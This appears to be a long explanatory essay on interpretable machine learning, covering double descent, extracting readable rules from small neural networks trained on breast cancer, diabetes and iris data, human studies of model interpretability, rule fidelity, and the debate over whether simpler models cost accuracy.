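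For example, suppose a linear model with one weight and no bias has to fit a single case in which the input is 0.1 and the answer is 1. The weight must be 10, so a measurement error of 0.1 in the next input shifts the output by 1. If the model also has a second input, with the value 1 in this case, many pairs of weights fit exactly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. The same measurement error in the first input then shifts the output by only 0.01. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, gradient descent that starts near zero selects this smallest solution in linear regression. Further inputs can't make the smallest solution larger, because their weights can always be 0.

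At the threshold, the model may have only one exact fit, so training must use it even if its weights are extreme. Beyond the threshold, training can settle on one with less extreme weights. Wilson therefore considers the number of parameters a poor proxy for complexity, and notes that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones. In one test, Wilson fitted three kinds of curve to data sets of varying size: a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that was larger for higher powers. The penalized curve matched or beat the other two at every size.

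Double descent does not mean that bigger networks are always better. *From Approximation to Emergence* rejects that reading and attributes the effect largely to variance, which can surge near the threshold and then decline. The effect also depends on how people train the network. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 passes through data in which 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the effect is most prominent with such label noise and weaker when training stops early. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that it should not appear under suitable regularization, meaning measures that favour simpler solutions. They think this may explain why studies of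 how language models improve with size generally don't find double descent.

Jin and Sendhoff's networks were probably too small to show double descent, so it does not refute their ranges. If fully connected, the largest networks would have 111 connections for 525 breast cancer cases, 101 for 576 diabetes cases and 83 for 120 iris flowers. The ranges hold for small networks, but a much larger, well-regularized network might have predicted better than any network on the front.

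Counting connections instead of hidden units or layer widths doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) notes that double descent also appears as pruning removes weights.

A front that extended past the threshold would have a more serious problem, because the smallest network with zero training error dominates every larger one. It ties on error and has fewer connections. NSGA-II would therefore keep a network near the peak in test error and discard the larger ones that predict better. Measuring accuracy on validation data during the search would avoid this, and Jin and Sendhoff mention earlier work by Fieldsend and Singh that did so.

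### Where the front bends

For insight, a user without a stated preference might start from a knee point, where the front bends sharply. Moving along the front in either direction from there worsens one objective a lot and improves the other only a little. One way to find the knee is to rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the ends of the front, and take the network farthest below the line. In the example front, C lies 0.31 below the line and B only 0.09, so C is the knee.

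The choice of network depends on the definition. On the breast cancer front, the sharpest change in gain among the smallest networks comes at four connections, where the gain drops from 0.175 to 0.022. The distance method would select at least five, because the front continues to much larger networks and one extra connection is a tiny part of that range. If the search had stopped at ten connections, the same method would have ranked four connections above five.

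A knee point also doesn't show whether anyone can follow the network, only where further accuracy starts to require much more complexity. For insight, Jin and Sendhoff choose the simplest networks that use at least one input, rather than those at the knee. These networks have four and five connections and yield short rules. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a more general procedure, in which domain experts inspect the whole front after the search and choose the compromise that suits the application. With either approach, it would help to know how large a model people can follow.

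### How large a model people can follow

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) mentions a finding that people easily interpret a model that uses at most seven pieces of information, though the number may vary with the task and the person. Experimental results are less clear-cut.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) and a small neural network. The data were synthetic, with two, three or five inputs, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no output for one case, using a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. They then predicted the output after a small change to one input, without a new worksheet.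 The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried throughout. Guessing would produce the right answer about 50% of the time on each task.

| Model | Calculated the output | Predicted the output after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The second task is probably the better test of understanding, since the first mostly requires careful arithmetic. On the second task, people did no better than chance with the neural network. Some participants needed more than half an hour to calculate a network's output.

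Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs. People took longer on models with more operations, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. Their accuracy showed no clear trend within the neural networks or the logistic regressions. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a ceiling at about 100 operations, but no other type of model in the study was that large, so the failures might be due to the type of model rather than its size. The four-connection breast cancer network needs only seven arithmetic steps, but this figure isn't directly comparable because Slack and colleagues count some computer operations that a person would not.

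A larger model may slow people down without making them less accurate. Slack and colleagues describe six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people each, on models made of if-then rules. People took longer to work through more complex rules, but the studies found no significant link between complexity and people's accuracy.

Some larger models are easier to use than smaller ones. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a decision tree and a much shorter list of rules, and did as well or better with the tree. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses human studies with mixed results, including one by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students judged some larger models easier to understand. Other things being equal, a network with fewer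 connections should be easier to follow, but counting parts is less useful for comparing a network with a tree or a list of rules.

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), varied the size of a model independently of whether people could see inside it. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts about each, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions on all but one of the test apartments. Differences in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

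In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten apartments for practice and twelve for testing. About a fifth of them had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed even worse than the people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled to typical American levels, gave the same result. So simplicity helped people predict the model's output, but only when they could see how the model worked.

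People can predict a model's output without understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people charts of made-up data over time, with highlighting marking the part a simulated AI had used to classify each chart. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The study varied correctness and not size, but it suggests that even an exact and simple explanation won't work for everyone.

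### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether understanding a model helps people notice when it goes wrong. They used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this inflated price less than people who didn't. The number of features had no strong effect.

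The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. Participants may also have anchored on their own earlier guess of what the model would predict, and those who understood the model well guessed higher. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people worked with the two-feature model, and half saw a warning about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights made smaller corrections, as before, when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

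Simplicity didn't make people rely on the model more appropriately either. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction, but they followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Different tasks seem to call for different kinds of explanation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that explanations with few parts worked better for predicting the model's outputs, while explanations that closely matched the model worked better for detecting its use of forbidden inputs.

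These results come from members of the public who judged one case after another, but experts who study a model before using it may do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, designed the misleading apartments after noticing the model's large weight on bathrooms. A doctor could examine the four-connection breast cancer network in the same way. Its only input is the uniformity of cell size, so a malignant tumour with a low score on that measure will get the same output as a benign one, whatever the other eight measurements show.

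## Reading rules off the simplest networks

The four-connection breast cancer network has one input and one hidden unit, so a few lines of algebra turn it into a rule. Its input, x₂, describes the uniformity of cell size. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database (WBCD)* (1991), William Wolberg, a doctor at the university's hospitals, examined cells drawn from patients' breasts with a fine needle and scored each feature from 1 (normal) to 10 (most abnormal). Jin and Sendhoff rescaled the scores, so x₂ runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

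### From weights to cut-offs

A lecture slide on this network gives its weights as

z = 8.21x₂ − 2.33 and output = 0.57 − 0.68 g(z),

where g(z) = z / (1 + |z|) is the curve used in the temperature network. As before, 1 means benign and 0 means malignant. Jin and Sendhoff want rules that apply only when the network is fairly confident, so they call a case benign if the output is at least 0.75, malignant if it is at most 0.25, and undecided in between.

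To find which scores count as benign, start from the output and work backwards:

1. An output of at least 0.75 requires 0.68 g(z) ≤ −0.18, so g(z) ≤ −0.265.
2. The curve reaches a value a when z = a / (1 − |a|). Here, that gives z ≤ −0.265 / 0.735 = −0.36.
3. Then 8.21x₂ ≤ 2.33 − 0.36 = 1.97, so x₂ ≤ 0.24.

The same steps for an output of at most 0.25 give g(z) ≥ 0.471, z ≥ 0.889 and x₂ ≥ 0.39. Since x₂ changes in steps of 0.1, the two bounds give the rules Jin and Sendhoff print: a case is classified as benign if x₂ is 0.2 or below, malignant if it is 0.4 or above, and undecided if it is 0.3.

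Any network of this shape can be inverted with one formula. If the hidden unit has weight w and bias b, and the output has weight v and bias c, then the output equals a threshold t at

x = (a / (1 − |a|) − b) / w, where a = (t − c) / v.

The signs of w and v determine which class lies on each side of the cut-off. If they match, the output rises with x. In the breast cancer network they differ (8.21 and −0.68), so the output falls as the cells look more abnormal, and low values of x mean benign. The two classes are easy to swap, as the lecture slide does. The slide's cut-off also doesn't follow from its weights.

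A network yields no rule if *a* falls outside the range from −1 to 1, because the curve never leaves that range and so no input can bring the output to the threshold. For example, if the temperature network had an output weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, its output would always lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 could still separate fever from no fever, but the network could not classify any patient under the stricter thresholds.

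### How often the breast cancer rules are right

The table shows the network's output for each cell size score and the number of cases in the data set with that score.

| Cell size score | Network's output | Benign cases | Malignant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 380 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 37 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.14 or less | 5 | 173 |

These outputs give a mean squared error of 0.051, the same as Jin and Sendhoff report for their network, so the weights on the slide are probably theirs.

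Jin and Sendhoff report that the two confident rules decide 602 of the 699 cases, 97.0% of them correctly. But the rules as printed leave only the 52 cases with a score of 3 undecided, so they decide 647 cases, 621 of them (96.0%) correctly. The published figures fit if the 45 cases with a score of 2 are also undecided, because the rules then decide 584 of 602 cases correctly. Perhaps the program that counted the cases used "below 0.2" where the paper has "0.2 or below".

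The rule that covers every case has a similar discrepancy. Using a single threshold of 0.5, Jin and Sendhoff print "benign if x₂ ≤ 0.3, otherwise malignant" and report an accuracy of 92.4%. The exact cut-off is 0.298, so the network's output for a score of 3 is just below 0.5, on the malignant side. Classifying those cases as malignant gives 646 correct answers, or 92.4%. Classifying them as benign, as in the printed rule, gives 648, or 92.7%.

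Rounding 0.298 to 0.3 therefore moves 52 cases across the boundary. The accuracy hardly changes, but the mix of mistakes changes a lot. The network misses 12 cancers and raises 41 false alarms, while the printed rule misses 37 and raises 14.

Jin and Sendhoff trained these networks on all the available data, so none of the accuracies are test scores. But a rule with one cut-off has little room to overfit, and a separate check suggests that accuracy falls only slightly on new cases. R-universe's *OneR* documents a program that looks for the best rule based on a single input, without a neural network. On 547 training cases, the program also chose cell size, counted scores above 2 as malignant, and was right 92.9% of the time. On 140 held-out cases, it was right on 127, or 90.7%. (The accompanying text gives 94.3% and reports no missed malignant cases, but the results table shows three.) With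 only 140 held-out cases, the difference between 92.9% and 90.7% could easily be chance.

A much simpler program finds nearly the same rule, so the neural network isn't needed to discover it. The advantage of the Pareto front is that the same search also produces increasingly complex rules.

The check also weakens Jin and Sendhoff's suggestion that cell size might be the most important input because the smallest useful network selects it. *breastcancer*, a documentation page for the same program's copy of the data, ranks all nine inputs on the 683 cases with no missing values. Cell size alone classifies 92.7% of the cases correctly, cell shape 91.5% and bare nuclei 91.2%. Cell size leads cell shape by only eight cases, so a slightly different sample of patients might have produced a rule about shape.

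### Adding a second input

The network with five connections uses bare nuclei (x₆) as well as cell size. With the strict thresholds, its rules are

- benign if 14x₂ + 8.55x₆ ≤ 5.81
- malignant if 14x₂ + 8.55x₆ ≥ 7.55.

They classify 680 cases, 97.2% of them correctly. A single threshold of 6.45 classifies 96.4% of all 699 cases correctly, which is 28 more cases than the four-connection network gets right.

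The extra input helps most where cell size is ambiguous. For a tumour with a cell size score of 3, the first term is 4.2. The rules then classify it as benign if the bare nuclei score is 1, leave it undecided if the score is 2 or 3, and classify it as malignant if the score is 4 or more.

This rule is harder to use than the previous one because the doctor has to multiply and add before comparing the result with a cut-off. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) distinguishes propositional rules, which compare one input at a time with fixed limits, from oblique rules, which compare weighted sums. The four-connection network gives a propositional rule and the five-connection network an oblique one. An oblique rule lets one input compensate for another. Here, raising cell size by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the bare nuclei value by about 0.16, which a doctor may or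 may not find medically plausible.

In both networks, accuracy is higher on decided cases than on all cases partly because the rules leave out the hardest ones, so a comparison with another model has to use the same cases. For example, *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports on rules extracted from five networks trained on Adult, a standard data set. The rules were right on 84.5% to 87.2% of the cases they covered, while the networks were right on 84.3% to 84.6% of all test cases. *Bern2Edge* concludes that the rules are at least as good as the networks on the covered cases, but showing this would require the networks' accuracy on those same cases, which may also be higher than their overall accuracy.

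### Reversed signs and missing cases

The diabetes data set has 768 people, of whom 500 tested negative, so always answering "negative" would be right 65.1% of the time. Jin and Sendhoff's four-connection network uses only plasma glucose concentration, scaled to between 0 and 1. With one threshold, it is right in 75.0% of all cases. The five-connection network adds body mass index and reaches 77.0%, classifying 15 more people correctly. Under the strict thresholds, the smaller network classifies 413 cases and the larger one 460, both with 85.4% accuracy.

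The printed rules for the smaller network can't produce these figures. They are

- positive if glucose ≤ 0.83
- negative if glucose ≥ 0.56.

A person with a glucose value of 0.7 meets both conditions and would be classified as both positive and negative. Every value meets at least one condition, so nobody would be undecided, yet Jin and Sendhoff report 355 undecided cases. Reversing the inequality signs gives "positive if glucose ≥ 0.83" and "negative if glucose ≤ 0.56". No value then meets both conditions, values between 0.56 and 0.83 are undecided, and high glucose correctly indicates diabetes.

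The single-threshold rule, printed as "positive if glucose ≤ 0.72, otherwise negative", has the same problem. Reversing a yes-or-no rule swaps its right and wrong answers, so if the intended rule is right 75% of the time, the printed one is right about 25% of the time. For the five-connection network, the printed rules assign "positive" to both sides. These are probably typing errors, since the accuracies make sense for the corrected rules. But a reader who wanted only the rules, which are the purpose of the exercise, would get the wrong ones.

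Wurm treats consistency as a property that can be studied without looking at the network. If two rules give different answers for the same input, no network can satisfy both, so at least one is wrong. But a consistent set of rules can still describe the network badly.

The iris rules have a gap instead of an overlap. The task is to identify three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. A network with eight connections is enough to separate the species setosa from the others without error, using either petal length (at most 2.4 cm) or petal width (at most 0.8 cm). A network with 13 connections separates all three species by petal width alone:

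- setosa if the width is at most 0.6 cm
- versicolor if it is between 1.1 and 1.6 cm
- virginica if it is at least 1.7 cm.

Jin and Sendhoff report that these rules classify 137 of the 150 flowers correctly (91.3%). The program documented by R-universe also uses petal width alone, with cut-offs at about 0.79 and 1.63 cm, and gets 144 right. Both figures come from the data used to fit the rules. They differ because seven versicolor flowers have petals exactly 1.0 cm wide, which falls between the first two of Jin and Sendhoff's rules. Lowering one of their limits from 1.1 to 1.0 cm would remove the difference without changing the species assigned to any other flower.

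### Networks with more hidden units

Inverting a network is easy when it has one hidden unit, because the output crosses each threshold at a single value of z. With two hidden units, a high activation in one can make up for a low activation in the other, so many combinations give the same output. Researchers have developed several methods for dealing with this.

In the mid-1990s, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu grouped the activations of each hidden unit into a few discrete levels. Suppose that after training and pruning, a network has two hidden units and computes

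output = 0.5 + 0.4h₁ + 0.3h₂.

Across the training cases, h₁ takes values close to −0.9, 0.1 or 0.8, and h₂ takes values close to −0.7 or 0.6. Replacing each activation with the nearest of these levels leaves only six combinations:

| | h₂ = −0.7 (low) | h₂ = 0.6 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| **h₁ = −0.9 (low)** | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| **h₁ = 0.1 (middle)** | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| **h₁ = 0.8 (high)** | 0.61 | 1.00 |

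With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is "yes" if h₁ is high, or if h₁ is in the middle and h₂ is high. The next step is to find which inputs put each unit at each level, such as "h₁ is high if the temperature is above 38.5 °C". Substituting these conditions into the first set of rules gives rules about inputs only.

The method works well if the activations form a few tight groups and each unit has few inputs. Otherwise, the rounding changes some answers, or the method needs more levels. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten hidden units with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, so it helps to prune the network first.

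At about the same time, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik instead ignored the hidden units and fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs. The network can also be run on made-up cases, so the tree isn't limited to the original training data. For the temperature network, suppose the records contain only four patients, at 36.8, 37.2, 38.6 and 39.4 °C. A tree fitted to the outputs for those four would probably split at 37.9 °C, halfway between 37.2 and 38.6. Running the network on a few more temperatures between those two would move the split to its true position, 38 °C. The method works with any model that produces outputs, but the tree reveals nothing about how the model computes them.

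Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, also build decision trees, but from the network's internal activations. They trace how an input activates the units of each layer, record this as a path of decisions, and merge the paths for different inputs into one tree. Their prototype shows that the procedure is feasible. However, a tree that follows every layer may be too large to read, even if it is faithful to the network.

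### Training networks to become rules

A network can also be trained to be easy to convert. Blasig, in *GDS* (1993), added a penalty that pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and the biases towards odd multiples of 3. With yes-or-no inputs, these values keep the sum z from falling between −3 and 3. The hidden units use the tanh curve, which is close to −1 at or below −3 and close to 1 at or above 3, so each unit behaves almost like a switch. For example, a unit with weights of 6 on "fever" and "cough" and a bias of −9 has learned "fever and cough", because it receives −9 if neither is present, −3 if one is, and 3 if both are.

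Blasig tested the method on recognising the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of DNA. The network started with about 5,000 parameters. Training reduced all but 61 of the weights to zero and left three hidden units. The network's test error was 6.75%, compared with 6.77% for an ordinary network. One hidden unit detects whether at least four of five positions match a particular short sequence, a rule that a biologist could check.

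On a second task, predicting whether German interest rates would rise over the next six months, the convertible network had a test error of 25%, against about 20% for an ordinary one. Blasig describes this as a sacrifice of 5% in performance. The test set was a fifth of 226 months, or about 45, so the difference is two or three months, which is weak evidence that the convertible network is less accurate.

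Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, go further and design a network in which every unit of the first layer is a rule from the start. All inputs are yes-or-no conditions, coded 1 and 0. Each unit computes

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and switches on only if y equals 1. This happens when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. A unit with a weight of 2 on "fever" and −1.5 on "vaccinated" gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for an unvaccinated patient with fever, −0.5 for a vaccinated patient with fever, and −1 or less for anyone without fever. The unit therefore means "fever and not vaccinated". The exact sizes of the weights don't matter, only their signs. The output unit answers "yes" if any of the selected rules applies.

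Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the number of rules and the number of conditions in them. This penalty is a closer measure of what people have to read than a count of connections in an ordinary network. But someone must turn measurements such as age into conditions such as "age ≤ 50" before training, and the network can only use the cut-offs chosen then.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) makes the same distinction between converting a network afterwards and building one that is already a formula. It argues that converting afterwards introduces a gap between the rules and the network, and that this gap can't be removed. Its networks use a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. If every unit meets a certain condition, the network is exactly equivalent to a formula. Otherwise, the method measures how far the formula departs from the network.

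That criticism seems too strong for the smallest networks. The four-connection breast cancer network was trained without regard to rules, yet the rule "malignant if x₂ > 0.298" gives the same answer as the network in every case. The rule omits the network's graded output, which distinguishes a borderline case (0.49) from a clear one (0.02). The criticism is more convincing for larger networks, because the levels or the tree usually replace the network's boundary with a simpler one.

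### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often the rules give the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. Two models can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree often. In the breast cancer example, the network is right on 646 of the 699 cases (92.4%) and the rounded rule on 648 (92.7%). But they give different answers for all 52 cases with a cell size score of 3 and agree on the other 647, so the rule's fidelity is 92.6%. Someone who compared only the accuracies might think the rule reproduced the network almost perfectly.

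The accuracies of the network and the rules only limit how low or high the fidelity can be. If the network is right on 95% of cases and the rules on 94%, fidelity could be anywhere from 89%, if they make entirely different mistakes, to 99%, if their mistakes match in all but one case in a hundred. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a system for extracting logical rules, reports accuracies above 95% for its networks and of 94% for its best rules. It takes this similarity as a sign of high fidelity, but counting matching answers directly would be better evidence.

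Rules can also be more accurate than the network they came from, in which case they must disagree with it. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules to imitate neural networks on three clinical benchmarks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on data like the training data, but more accurate on data that differed from it. *NeuroRule* suggests that the rules had captured underlying principles that carry over to new conditions. That helps someone who wants to understand the disease or make predictions, but not someone who wants to know what the network will do under those conditions, since the rules don't show the network's extra mistakes.

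*NeuroRule* also found that rules trained to imitate a network were usually more accurate than rules evolved directly from the data by an otherwise similar system, EVOTER. Its explanation is that the network's answers are more regular than the original records. For example, if a nurse mislabelled one of many similar patients, the network may still give them all the same answer, so the rules don't have to account for the error. Even a user who only cares about the data may therefore have a reason to train the larger network first.

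Fidelity depends on the cases used to measure it. Wurm notes that researchers often use the word for agreement with the training data rather than with the network, and studies the stricter question of whether a rule holds for every possible input. For networks with ReLU activations, this problem is co-NP-complete. A counterexample that refutes a rule can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly confirm a correct rule for every network. Wurm proves that the problem is hard by building a network whose output reaches 1 only if a given logical formula has a solution. Confirming that the output is always below 1 then means proving that the formula has no solution, which is known to be hard.

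The difficulty concerns the worst case as networks grow, and doesn't affect very small networks. The nine breast cancer scores allow a billion combinations, which a computer can check one by one for a network this small. The four-connection network uses only one of the nine scores, so a person can check a rule against all ten possible inputs by hand and would find the disagreement at a score of 3.

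## Checking whether a simpler model costs accuracy

A rule that a doctor can check by hand may still be a poor choice if a larger model would catch more cancers. Comparing networks on the same front can't settle this, because the strongest competitor may be a different kind of model. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a user can have both accuracy and interpretability if the set of accurate models includes at least one interpretable model. Otherwise, the user has to give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model. Researchers disagree about how often this is necessary.

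### Forests and single trees

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman made an influential case that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. He compared decision trees with random forests, which train many trees on random variations of the data and combine their predictions by voting. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

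Voting helps because a tree can change a lot when its training data change a little. If five trees are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Real trees share many mistakes, so voting improves accuracy less. But following a forest's answer means working through hundreds of trees.

Newer results support Breiman's view that forests are more accurate than single trees, but the size of the gap depends on how carefully someone trains the single tree. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) compares several kinds of model on 35 data sets. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With default settings, the forest beat the single tree on all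 35 data sets, by a median of 0.131. When Kadra and colleagues tuned the trees, allowing each at most 26 end points, the median gap between these trees and the default forests was only 0.038.

The tuned trees also beat the default trees on 32 of the 35 data sets. On one set of bank marketing records, the default tree scored 1.000 on the training data and 0.703 on the test data, while the tuned tree scored 0.900 and 0.903. Much of the default tree's shortfall therefore came from overfitting, and limiting its size made it more accurate and easier to read.

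### When a restriction raises or lowers the error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how this can happen without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable before seeing the training data, and that training then has to choose among those. The error on new cases has two parts:

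error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class can reach. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because training has limited data and may pick a worse model. Restricting the class can't lower the approximation error, since every model in the smaller class is also in the larger one. But it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training data by chance.

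Suppose the best model in the larger class has an error of 3% and the best interpretable model has an error of 5%. In the table, the estimation error is assumed to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases.

| Training cases | Larger class | Interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% + 6% = 9% | 5% + 1% = 6% |
| 1,000 | 3% + 1.9% = 4.9% | 5% + 0.3% = 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 3% + 0.2% = 3.2% | 5% + 0.03% = 5.0% |

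With 100 cases the interpretable model is more accurate, but with 100,000 it is almost two points less accurate. Studies that find a loss, a gain or no difference can therefore all be correct. The larger class of models may also catch up with fewer cases than the table suggests, because if it contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases rather than to the square root of that number.

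Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, it may be hard to find. Suppose a patient needs a test if they have "fever and cough, or a rash, or recent travel". No fast method can reliably learn rules of this form, with three alternatives each made of yes-or-no conditions, from data unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. But Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the task becomes feasible if the learner may write the same rule as "(fever or rash or travel) and (cough or rash or travel)". The learner can start with every possible group of three conditions joined by "or" and delete each group that is false for some patient who needs the test. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are up to 64,000 groups to start from, and the final rule may keep too many of them for anyone to read.

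### Limits on simpler explanations

The central theorem of Rao (2025), *The Limits of AI Explainability*, is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must differ from that model on at least one input. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The paper's theorems concern an explanation's fidelity to a given model, so they don't prove that simple models must be less accurate.

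This follows almost directly from the definition. If a shorter program matched the model everywhere, it would be a program for the model, so the model would have been simpler than assumed. The theorem allows the explanation and the model to differ on as few as one input out of billions, and the explanation might be right on that input.

Two of the stronger theorems are wrong as stated. In one, Rao claims that for a yes-or-no function whose answers are random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that lists three quarters of the answers and gives "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full list.

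The other theorem gives a minimum error for explaining any function whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate. A function that always outputs 5 meets this condition, yet a one-line explanation describes it exactly. The proof assumes that every function changes as much as the condition allows.

The central theorem still supports a modest warning to regulators that they can't, in general, demand explanations that are both much simpler than a model and exact for every input. But it isn't evidence that an interpretable model will predict less accurately.

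### The case against a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, Rudin writes, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones if the inputs are well prepared. Rudin also criticizes a chart by DARPA, a US defence research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but has no units and plots no data.

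Rudin's other objection is that most comparisons use a fixed data set, whereas real projects revise their data. Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records came about, and fixing these improved accuracy significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse. A black box might also have improved with the corrected data, but it would have helped less in finding the errors.

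Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of both kinds of error. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

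This is a good reason to doubt that courts need COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

Complexity can also reduce accuracy in use when a model needs many manual entries. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A test on clean data would not show the resulting loss of accuracy.

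Rudin has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports never finding a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience. To test it more widely, Rudin proposes requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Many models with similar accuracy

Breiman also supplied an idea that critics of the trade-off now use. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class that satisfy

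training error ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ,

where θ is a margin that the user chooses. For example, if the class contains only breast cancer rules with one input, a margin of two points is wide enough to include the best rules for cell size, cell shape and bare nuclei. *Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that near-optimal models may rely on different inputs, as these do. Finding a simple, accurate model therefore reveals one way to predict the outcome, which other accurate models may not share.

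A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that some simple model is accurate. Suppose 1% of the models in a large class belong to the set, and simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that none of n simple models belongs to the set is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% when n reaches 459. If only 0.1% of the models belonged to the set, 459 simple models would have a 37% chance of including an accurate one.

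Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't scattered at random, so they give a second argument. It assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model near it, meaning one with similar outputs, and that a small change in outputs causes only a small change in error. If a complex model is well inside the margin, the simple model near it will then be inside the margin too. A larger set of models within the margin has room for more of these simple models.

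The inference fails if either condition is false. The first can be false even when there are many accurate models. Suppose everyone with a certain disease has either a fever or a cough but not both, everyone else has both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Many neural networks can learn this pattern perfectly, but a weighted sum with one cut-off is right at most 75% of the time, because no simple model of that form is close to the accurate ones. The second condition can be false when error is measured as the number of wrong answers. For example, just rounding the breast cancer cut-off changed the answer in 52 cases.

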